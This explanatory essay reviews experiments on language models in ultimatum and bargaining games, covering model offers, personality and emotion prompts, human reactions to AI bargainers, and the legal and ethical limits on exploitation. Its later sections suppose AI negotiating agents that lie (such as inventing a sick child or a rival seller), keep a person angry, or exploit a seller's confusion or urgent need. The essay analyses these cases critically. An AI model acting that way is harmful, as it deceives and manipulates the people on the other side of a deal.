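The next table uses Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression to approximate what each model would advise a person to offer another person out of $10. It also estimates what the person making that offer would earn if the responders were Calvillo and Burgeno's students, assuming the students accept offers below $1 no more often than offers of $1 and always accept offers above $5.

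| Model | Suggested offer | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $4.90 | About $4.80 |
| Mistral 7B | $7.00 | $3.00 |
| Gemma 3 | Almost nothing | At most $2.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.15 | At most $2.00 |
| Large Llama | $0.10 | At most $2.00 |
| Small Llama | $8.50 | $1.50 |

Only DeepSeek's advice comes close to the best offer, which is an even split. Three models advise offering next to nothing, and the students would refuse at least four out of five such offers. Mistral and the small Llama advise offering far more than is needed for a deal. Even so, a proposer who gave away $7, as Mistral advises, would earn more than one who offered a few cents.

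The two errors need different corrections. A client whose agent overpays can set a maximum offer of $5. That limit does not help a client whose agent offers 15 cents, because that agent must predict more accurately how often people refuse.

### How much money the models give up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much of the possible payoff each model forgoes as proposer. They assume that every human responder accepts an offer of 25 percent or more and refuses anything less. A proposer dividing $10 can then keep at most $7.50. A model that offers $2.50 forgoes nothing, one that offers an even split forgoes a third of the $7.50, and one that offers $2 forgoes all of it.

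By Araujo and Uhlig's measure, DeepSeek loses 31 percent of the payoff when it advises one person about another, GPT-5 mini loses 92 percent, and Gemma loses 100 percent. However, no proposer could average $7.50 against the students, who accepted $2 only 27 percent of the time and $3 only 45 percent. An offer of $2.50 would probably earn less than $3 on average. DeepSeek's near-equal splits, despite their measured loss, are close to the best offer against the students. The finding that GPT-5 mini and Gemma lose heavily is more reliable, because their offers are well below what most people accept.

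When the responder is another AI, Araujo and Uhlig replace the 25 percent with the average minimum that the same model stated for that situation. This can also mislead. GPT-5 mini appears to forgo 96 percent when it advises a person who faces an AI, even though its own minimum as a responder averages less than 1 percent. This is probably because its smallest offers fell slightly below that average, and the method assumes that every offer below the average is refused.

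DeepSeek's advice for playing against an AI forgoes 100 percent of the possible gain because it suggests offering about 10 percent, which is less than DeepSeek itself demands as the responder. DeepSeek evidently does not use its own minimum to predict what another AI would accept.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally lose more when the responder is human. Most of their comparisons support this, but DeepSeek's advice is a large exception. Their table has no such comparison for the small Llama advising a person or for DeepSeek playing for itself.

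None of the six is a current frontier model, and five were small enough for Araujo and Uhlig to run on an ordinary notebook computer. The results show that models can differ greatly on the same question but are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would offer.

### The reasons models give

Each model had to write a rationale with its number. GPT-5 mini justified a 1 percent offer this way: "Since the responder is rational, they should accept any amount > 0." Mistral, advising a person playing against an AI, recommended giving away $9 and keeping $1, which it described as a fair way to make acceptance likely. Many of the rationales for generous offers treat refusal as the main danger and mention fairness mostly as a way to prevent it.

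Some rationales misuse game theory by calling the game zero-sum, although a refusal costs both players money, or by recommending tit-for-tat in a one-round game. Araujo and Uhlig also object to rationales that call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium. This is true only in the weak sense that any split can be one, and it gives the proposer no reason to offer so much.

Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge that a model's rationale may not reveal how it arrived at its offer. The models kept appealing to fairness even as their offers changed with the stake or the opponent. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to judge such explanations. Three annotators mostly agreed on whether a model's offer matched its stated reasoning, but agreed much less on whether the reasoning matched the personality assigned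 in the prompt.

Both papers suggest that training models to be helpful and cooperative makes them too generous, but neither compares a model before and after that training. Yadav and colleagues say they cannot rule out other causes, such as the text a model originally learned from.

### Prompting a personality

If a model's default offers are poor, its developer might try to change them by giving it a personality. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, tested how far this works on 17 open models, with over 400,000 decisions and a comparison group of 4,166 people. Their prompts described five levels of the "dark factor" of personality, a measure of how readily someone pursues their own gain at others' expense. The levels ranged from a person who rarely harms others to one who may enjoy other people's suffering.

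A proposer with €40 chose between an equal split and one that left the responder €8. Models prompted with the lowest level of the dark factor chose the equal split 91 percent of the time, and those prompted with the highest level chose it 17 percent of the time. Among people, the rate fell less, from 90 to 34 percent.

The same prompts had much less effect on responders, who had to accept or refuse the €8. The models accepted it 69 percent of the time at the lowest level, 92 percent at the middle level and 75 percent at the highest. Five of the models accepted every offer at every level. In Ferraz and colleagues' data on people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest, which contradicts their repeated statement that people with dark personalities accept unfair offers more readily.

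On average, the models accepted 80 percent of the unfair offers and people accepted 81 percent, but the two groups differed in who refused. The people most willing to harm others usually refused, while models told to play such a person usually accepted. A developer who wants an agent to refuse bad offers therefore can't rely on giving it a ruthless personality. Such an agent may be greedy as a proposer and still easy to exploit as a responder.

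Yadav and colleagues used simpler personalities. They told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them play 2,700 games over $10. A refusal led to another offer, for up to five rounds, so refusing early cost much less than in the ordinary game. Two fair players always reached a deal. Greedy proposers called their opening offers greedy in 896 of 899 games, but on average they ended up with only 60 to 64 percent of the money. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70 percent.

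### Prompting theory of mind and emotion

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether models play more like people when prompted to use theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone believes and wants. Before each move, some models had to write down their own beliefs, desires and intentions, some the opponent's, and some both. Others reasoned step by step without this instruction, or gave no reasoning.

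Proposers that reasoned about the opponent's mind came closer to the expected offers than those that reasoned step by step, by 0.16 on the paper's scale. But proposers that wrote no reasoning did almost as well, coming closer than the step-by-step proposers by 0.14. When Yadav and colleagues allowed for similarities between games played under the same conditions, most differences between reasoning methods were no longer statistically reliable.

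The score also measures how closely a model's behavior matches ranges that the researchers set in advance for a typical greedy, fair or selfless person. A proposer could score well by offering what its assigned personality calls for, without predicting anything about the responder. So the experiment cannot show whether writing about an opponent's mind helps a model choose a more profitable offer.

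Emotions may change refusals more than personalities do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity in a direction associated with that feeling. Like people, Qwen3 refused unfair offers more often when made sad or disgusted. Sadness also made it give more away in a dictator game.

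The prompts often had exaggerated effects. In a separate test, Qwen3 normally gambled when the odds were good, but after a prompt describing fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Changing its internal activity had smaller effects that were closer to human behaviour but less reliable.

These experiments change the model's own simulated emotion, so they do not test whether a proposer offers more to an opponent who pretends to be angry or desperate. To test that, researchers would have to vary the opponent's messages while keeping the lowest offer the opponent will actually accept the same.

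Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3 set a lower price for selling an item than for buying it, whereas people usually do the opposite. If the seller in the used-car sale let such a model set her minimum price, it might be too low even before a buyer put any pressure on the model.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

GPT-5 mini's rationale assumes that the responder cares only about money. Other experiments suggest that models often overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and other models predicted more rational choices than people made in a large dataset of human decisions. People make a similar mistake about each other, and the models' predictions matched people's expectations of others better than their actual behaviour. Models may therefore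 have learned from their training data how people think others behave, rather than how people actually behave.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, studied a game in which the best choice depends on how far other players reason. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others all pick 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium, zero. In the first experiment with people, nobody chose zero and only 6 percent chose numbers below 10, so a player who chose zero would have lost.

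The researchers described groups of human players to five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models generally chose as if their opponents were more sophisticated than human players assume. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the result as models playing "too smart" and losing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found that people also choose lower numbers when they play against language models.

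However, the models missed part of the reasoning themselves. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so zero can never do worse than any other choice, but none of the models recognised this. An agent can therefore overestimate how much people reason and still miss the best move itself.

Models do not overestimate people's rationality in every game. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a study of a money-request game in which models reasoned less deeply than people. In the ultimatum game, a model that gives away $7 out of $10 is not counting on its opponent to accept a small gain. So a developer can't correct every model by telling it that people are less rational than it assumes. That advice might help GPT-5 mini, but it could make Mistral guard even more against refusal.

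### Stronger models in longer negotiations

More capable models bargain well in some realistic settings. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a business school's negotiation course and reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. In these cases, negotiators can create value and learn about the other side through conversation, which they can't do with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. GPT-5's results therefore don't establish that it would choose the right offer when splitting $10 with a stranger.

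*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compares more than 30 models in over 5,000 negotiations about dividing items, agreeing on treaties and setting budgets. As models became more capable, they wasted less of the total value, but the stronger ones also took more from weaker opponents. Play changed from fair to exploitative among models at the current frontier. Differences in ability mattered least in the treaty negotiations, so the form of a negotiation can partly protect a weaker agent.

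Bargainers can also earn similar scores in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), models performed about as well as people overall by making concessions that other models usually accepted. People made fairer offers, which other players refused more often. A model that concedes to avoid refusal might do much worse against an opponent that expects it to concede.

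### When a responder accepts almost anything

GPT-5 mini loses nothing by having a minimum of 0.23 percent when proposers offer everyone $4. But a proposer who knows that minimum can offer it 3 cents out of $10. In the used-car sale, where the two sides divide a gain of $3,000, 0.23 percent is about $7, so a buyer who expected the seller's agent to behave this way could offer $5,007 for a car he values at $8,000.

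An opponent can learn a language model's minimum acceptable offer much more easily than a human stranger's, because anyone with access to the same model can test thousands of offers on it before the real negotiation begins. These tests would be less useful if the agent's user had given it private instructions, but many users may leave the default behaviour unchanged.

Suppose a proposer offers the model a few cents if he recognises it, which happens with probability q, and $4 otherwise. The model earns about 4 × (1 − q) dollars on average, or $2 if proposers recognise it half the time. A responder with a firm minimum of $4 would earn $4 whether or not it was recognised, as long as a proposer who recognised it also knew about the minimum. As with a human responder's threshold, the minimum would cost money only against proposers who offered less without knowing about it.

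The seller should not rely on the model's personality to hold this minimum, because the prompts changed responders little in the experiment by Ferraz and colleagues. Software outside the model could enforce it instead. For *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) built a program that checks agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation before the other side receives them. A similar program could block any acceptance below the seller's minimum, even if a buyer persuaded the model to take less. It could also apply a rule such as Yudkowsky's, accepting low offers with a set probability.

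The best model to send also depends on which models other people send. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues study this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by treating each language-model agent as a possible strategy in a larger game and looking for equilibria among them. An agent that accepts almost anything could do well among generous proposers, but it would do badly once enough clients switched to agents that recognised and exploited it.

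### Telling prediction from recall

A model that offers $5 out of $10 may have predicted how the responder will react, or it may be repeating a well-known result, since its training data probably include many descriptions of the ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig call the second possibility "parrot mode" and thought that it played little or no role, but they based this on the models' rationales, which are weak evidence of how the models chose.

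The models react to whether the responder is human, but this doesn't show that they are predicting anyone's behaviour. A model could have learned to associate people with fair splits and computers with selfish ones. Tests with responders who don't behave as the well-known results would predict could provide more convincing evidence.

Suppose one group of responders accepts $2 out of $10 in 90 percent of cases and $5 in 95 percent, while another refuses everything below $6. Offering $2 to the first group earns an average of $7.20, compared with $4.75 for an even split. The best offer to the second group is $6. A model that repeats the usual human result will offer both groups $4 or $5, and one that assumes responders are self-interested will offer both $1. A model that uses what it knows about each group should offer $2 to the first and $6 to the second.

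Giving the model these rates would test only whether it can do the calculation. A harder test would be to show it a few of a responder's past decisions and have it estimate the lowest offer she would accept. Researchers could also present the game as a house sale or a wage dispute, with unfamiliar numbers and no mention of the experiment. They could then test the model on responders whose decisions had not been published before it was trained, and compare its offers with the best possible ones.

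Researchers should also ask the model separately how likely a person is to accept each offer. Suppose the model is splitting $10 and predicts an 85 percent chance of acceptance for $4 and 95 percent for $5. It should offer $4, which earns $5.10 on average instead of $4.75. If it offers $5 anyway, it may be avoiding risk, or it may not be using its own prediction. Changing the amount the proposer receives after a refusal would help to distinguish these explanations. When that amount rises, the proposer loses less from a refusal, so a model that weighs the risk of refusal should lower its offer, while one that recalls a standard answer need not.

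Another approach is to change the model's internal activity and observe its behaviour. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, looked for internal features connected with altruism in Llama 3.3 70B and strengthened them while the model responded to offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. Across this and three other tasks, changing internal features often influenced behaviour more than a simple personality prompt, although prompts with worked examples narrowed the gap. A similar experiment on a proposer could look for internal activity that represents the chance of refusal. If the model offered more when that expectation was raised and less when it was lowered, this would be much stronger evidence that it predicts refusals than a rationale mentioning the responder's feelings.

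## Bargaining with people, and the limits on exploiting them

AI agents already bargain with people on behalf of companies. Walmart's chatbots negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and customers of the clothes retailer ASOS can haggle with a bot (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*). Such an agent could predict refusals from the acceptance rates of Calvillo and Burgeno's students, but those students thought other people had made the offers. If people respond differently to an AI's offers, the agent will start with the wrong acceptance curve.

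### How people treat a player labelled AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the split by choosing the same one and holding it for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds together, and one round, drawn at random, determined each player's bonus.

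All the players were human, but each saw the other two labelled either Human or AI, and nobody knew their own label. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled Human. Since people made every decision under the same rules, weak bargaining by an AI cannot explain the gap.

The gap began with the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind first offered an average of 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled AI offered 3.23 and 2.58. Players labelled AI also had a share in 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled Human. But Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29 percent of the gap to this exclusion and 71 percent to worse terms in the agreements that players labelled AI did join. Even when all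 three players agreed, those labelled AI earned about 12 pence less.

The gap stayed about the same over the ten rounds, although players had plenty of time to see that the "AI" bargained like a person. It was almost twice as large in groups with two Humans and one AI as in groups with two AIs and one Human, which is a concern for anyone who sends an agent to bargain with a group of people.

The gap was 16.0 pence among participants who had read that the AI players were independent agents, and 14.8 pence among those who had read that the AI players might be making decisions for a person. The possibility of a human client therefore made little difference, but Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out an effect large enough to matter, because their equivalence test narrowly missed the usual standard (p = 0.051).

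The design does not show why people offered less. A player may expect an AI to accept a smaller share, or may think it deserves less. An agent could correct the first belief by consistently refusing low offers, but the second might persist however often the agent refused. The analysis also leaves out nearly a third of the people who joined a group, mostly because they dropped out, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether the dropout rate depended on the labels.

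### Lower offers to AI responders

Two experiments with real language models also found lower offers. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played several games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for another participant, who received the money. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered 4.81 out of 10 when the other participant would decide and 4.53 when ChatGPT would decide.

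If a client's agent insists on at least $4.60 because people usually offer each other more than that, it will turn down the average offer that people make to ChatGPT.

Dvorak and colleagues found no such penalty when people could not tell whether they were dealing with a person or with ChatGPT. This gives clients a reason to hide their agents. The participants seem to have understood this, since they delegated 41 percent of their decisions when nobody would know and 38 percent when the other player would know. But hiding an agent may be illegal in the EU, where Article 50 of the AI Act generally requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are talking to one.

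Fu and colleagues used a game with counter-offers. The first player proposes a split of 100 points. If the second player refuses, she makes a counter-offer, and if he refuses that, he makes a final offer. Each round of delay multiplies his points by 0.6 and hers by 0.4.

Backward induction gives the textbook opening offer. At the last stage, a self-interested second player would accept an offer of zero, so the first player could take all 100 points. At the second stage, those 100 points are worth 60 to him, so the second player has to offer him 60 and keeps 40. At the first stage, her 40 points are worth 16, so he offers her 16.

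The 78 participants, mostly students in Osaka, offered far more than that. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 games with a person, but in only 9 of 130 with the model. People who moved first also ended up with more points against the model (56.3) than against another person (51.4).

By contrast, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultimatum bargaining* that subjects generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its own gains or was left unexplained.

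### Do people refuse an AI's low offers more often?

An agent that makes offers needs to know how often people will refuse them, but the experiments conflict more sharply on this. In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, described in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, people often refused unequal offers from a computer, but less often than from a person. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the opposite in a 21-round ultimatum game.

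| Experiment | Refusal of low offers from an AI or computer |
|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | Less often than from a person |
| Borthakur and colleagues | More often than from a person |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Slightly more often: the average threshold was 4.17 out of 10 instead of 4.12 |
| Fu and colleagues | About equally often: people accepted 86.0 percent from the model and 85.3 percent from a person |
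| Ozkes and colleagues | No general difference |

The machines in these experiments were quite different. In Sanfey's experiment, nobody would have received the computer's share, whereas in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT was playing for a participant. People may also see more intention in a language model's offer than in one from a 2003 computer.

The comparison by Fu and colleagues covers only a narrow range of offers. GPT-5.4's opening offer was 40 points in 128 of 130 games, so the result is almost no evidence of how people would respond to an AI that offered 20. Responders also lost less by refusing than they would in the ultimatum game, because they could make a counter-offer. The result also changed with experience, and in the last five rounds people were less likely to accept a low offer from a person than from the model. Fu and colleagues suggest that people had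 come to see a person's low offer as deliberate and the model's as less blameworthy.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied norms rather than behaviour. In two experiments, 2,658 people in Britain and the United States rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, and earned a bonus for giving the most common answer. They rated an even split as the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a language model acting for a person made it. But when the other side could not refuse, they rated every split that favoured the proposer as less appropriate if the model chose it than if a person did.

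Participants thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, but they found it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer of more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such generosity seems unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. The finding about generous offers conflicts with the results of Borthakur and colleagues, whose participants were less likely to refuse such offers from an AI. The results may differ because Niszczota and Antoniou asked what people approve of in a single game, while Borthakur and colleagues observed what people did over 21 rounds.

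Even a small shift can change the agent's best offer, because offers of $4 and $5 earn almost the same against the students. Because the evidence is so divided, a developer cannot correct the students' curve by adding or subtracting a few points. The agent needs acceptance rates from people who know they are dealing with an AI, preferably in the same kind of deal.

### When refusing would hurt a person

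People may be more reluctant to refuse an AI's offer if refusing would lose a person money. Fu and colleagues tested this by sometimes paying a participant what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else. People then accepted 97.6 percent of the AI's low offers, compared with 86.0 percent when nobody received its earnings. If those rates held for an offer of $4 out of $10, the proposer would average $5.86 instead of $5.16. Ozkes and colleagues likewise found people more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

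But participants did not offer the model significantly more when a person might benefit, and Godazgar and colleagues found little benefit from calling the AI a delegate. Having a human client may therefore help an agent more when it makes offers than when it receives them. Someone who refuses the agent's offer takes money away from the client, while someone who offers the agent a little less may feel that he is only bargaining. The evidence is thin, since Fu and colleagues had 26 people in each condition and left participants to infer that another person might lose money.

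An agent that knows this has a reason to mention its client. It could truthfully tell the other side that a family will receive the money, which is a relevant fact, or it could lie, for example by inventing a sick child.

### Respecting an objection and exploiting a weakness

A true statement and a false one might both raise the chance of acceptance, and an agent that only maximises its client's earnings has no reason to prefer the true one. It would be equally indifferent to why a person accepts a particular price.

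The used car in the earlier example is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a price of $6,500 splits the gain evenly. Suppose the buyer's agent predicts that the owner will refuse $5,600 as insulting. It therefore offers $6,500, and she accepts. The agent has used a prediction about her feelings, but she is better off for it and would have little reason to object if she learned how it chose the price.

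Now suppose the agent notices that she has confused her car with an older model and that she thinks nobody will pay more than $5,200. If it offers her $5,200, it gets $1,300 more than it would from an even split. She would turn the offer down if the agent explained its reasoning.

The owner's anger can also help the agent. If she is furious with another bidder, she may accept a lower price from the agent to make sure he doesn't get the car. The agent could simply benefit from her anger, or it could keep her angry by repeating what the other bidder said about her.

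Urgent need is harder to judge because the owner may understand her situation perfectly. Suppose her rent is due on Friday and she will owe a $400 penalty unless she sells the car by then. Failing to sell now would leave her with the equivalent of $4,600, so she would be right to accept $4,700. Her need lowers the value of her outside option and raises the total gain from a deal to $3,400. Splitting that gain evenly gives a price of $6,300, only $200 less than before. An agent that offers $4,700 takes another $1,600 because it knows she can't wait.

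Asking whether someone would still accept a deal once it was explained therefore shows whether the agent is using their confusion, but not whether it is using their need. The owner might resent the $4,700 offer if she knew the reason for it, but she would still have to take it. A rule that protects her has to limit how much of the gain the agent may take, or forbid the agent to use what it knows about her rent.

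An agent may also take advantage of people without looking for a weakness. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which people adjusted their counter-offers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds, so an agent that opened every negotiation with the same low price could end up taking the most from poorer people.

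### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned two practices relevant to bargaining since February 2025. The first is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second is the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if nobody intended the distortion, but only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

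If an agent recognised that the car's owner had dementia and talked her into selling for $500, the second ban would probably apply. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a seller with rent due on Friday. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable group, and someone temporarily short of cash may not qualify. The list does not include anger or an ordinary mistake by a healthy adult. The first ban could still protect such people if the agent used a manipulative or deceptive technique, such as inventing a rival seller or a deadline.

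The requirement of significant harm leaves out many small losses. The Act does not say how bad a price has to be to count, and a court might well decide that overpaying by $300 for a used car is not enough. An agent that took $300 from each of 10,000 people would gain $3 million, but it is harder to decide whether those losses add up to significant harm than whether one person lost her savings.

Article 5 also does not prohibit ordinary hard bargaining, so an agent can open low, refuse to move and keep its client's limit secret. Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes, such as selling her own car, does not have the legal duties of a professional user, but the company that supplies the agent is still covered. Other laws, including those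 on fraud and consumer protection, may apply where Article 5 does not.

### What AI developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. The constitution also rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

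Under these rules, an agent buying the car could keep quiet about its client's willingness to pay $8,000. It could not claim that he would never pay more than $5,500, or invent a second car he was about to buy instead. The rules are less clear about the seller whose rent is due. An offer of $4,700 contains no false statement and does not try to persuade her of anything. The model has to judge whether the offer is "considerate".

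The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from using psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts to steer the user towards its own agenda. In a negotiation, however, the user is usually the agent's client, so the person on the other side is protected only by more general rules against helping users do illegal or harmful things.

A model may not follow its developer's published rules in every negotiation. A company that deploys an agent can add its own checks, such as a minimum price. Software can easily block an offer above a fixed limit, but recognising when a seller is confused is much harder.

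### The case for bargaining hard

A client who hires an agent expects it to take her side. If her agent gives away $1,000 because the buyer seems nice, it is being generous with her money. People who hire a lawyer or an estate agent accept that the other side can hire one too, and that the other side's representative will try to get a better deal for its own client.

Participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's experiments seem to partly share this view. They found it as appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on a person's behalf as for the person to refuse it, so a firm minimum should not offend them more when software enforces it. They also objected when a model gave away more than half of its client's money.

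Hard bargaining can also increase an agent's gains. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, statistical agents that made aggressive proposals captured more of the gains than people or language models did, even though the other players often rejected those proposals. And if people offer an AI less from the start, an agent that concedes easily worsens its client's existing disadvantage.

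These arguments justify opening low, staying silent and walking away, but they do not obviously justify exploiting the owner's confusion about her car. A client is entitled to her agent's effort, but she has no right to cheat a buyer, and delegating the sale does not give her one.

### The case against, and the evidence on retaliation

A human negotiator sometimes notices that the other side is confused or desperate. An agent that handles thousands of negotiations can look for signs of this in every message and test which ones predict a concession. People who would otherwise rarely face a negotiator skilled enough to exploit them could then face one whenever they buy something.

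The usual practical argument against exploiting people is that they will retaliate when they find out. Suppose a company's agent can keep $7 of $10 instead of $5 by exploiting a customer. If she finds out, she never deals with the company again, and it loses the $5 it would have made on each later deal. With four later deals, the company would lose $20, so exploiting her for an extra $2 is profitable only if the chance that she finds out is below 10 percent. But if she is selling her only car, there are no later deals to lose, so this threat doesn't deter the company.

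People may also retaliate less against an AI than against a person. In the survey after the experiment by Fu and colleagues, participants who had faced a person were more likely than those who had faced the model to say they had refused or retaliated against unfair offers, and they reported more anger. Those who had faced the model were somewhat more likely to say they had tested how little it would accept.

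*AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants on how people respond to an unfair allocation. They blamed an AI less than a person for the same treatment. After unfair treatment by an AI, they were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision. Unfair treatment by an AI may therefore harm people other than its client and its victim, because it makes people less inclined to defend fairness elsewhere.

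People trust an AI agent less than they trust a person, even before the AI has done anything wrong. In a trust game run by Dvorak and colleagues, 74 percent of players trusted a person, and 62 percent trusted ChatGPT acting on a person's behalf. A few widely reported cases of exploitation could plausibly lower trust in AI agents further, and honest agents would then get worse offers too.

None of these experiments told people afterwards that an agent had found a weakness in them and exploited it, so they do not show how people would react to learning this. People might blame the company instead of the software, and Niszczota and Antoniou warn that those who delegate decisions cannot simply pass the blame to a machine. Still, there is little evidence so far that anger will restrain AI bargainers as well as it restrains human ones. If a company has less to fear from the people its agent exploits,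 preventing exploitation will depend more on legal limits and developers' rules.

### Letting predictions raise an offer but not lower it

A developer could allow an agent to use personal information only in the other side's favour. The agent would first work out what to offer someone it knew nothing about. It could then raise that offer if it learned that the other person would refuse it, but could not lower it because she seemed confused, desperate or easy to please.

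The choices of Calvillo and Burgeno's students give an idea of what this one-way rule would cost a proposer. Without the rule, knowing who had accepted $3 before raises his average from $4.80 to about $5.70. Under the rule, he could set the standard offer at $4 and raise it to $5 for people who had refused $3. Those who had accepted $3 would all accept $4, and he would average about $5.25. He would keep half of the gain from the information, and nobody would get a worse offer because of it.

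The rule does not correct mistakes. If the car's owner thinks nobody will pay more than $5,200, the agent's standard offer protects her only if it is higher than that. A separate instruction could require the agent to point out an obvious misunderstanding about the car or the terms before it accepts a deal. The agent could still keep its client's limit secret.

The standard offer also depends on who counts as a stranger. A company that buys cars only from people who are behind on their rent could calculate its standard offer from those people alone. Its agent would never lower an offer because of a seller's personal situation, since the standard offer would already take advantage of every seller's need. To prevent this, the developer would have to base the standard offer on sellers in general, including those who don't need to sell quickly.
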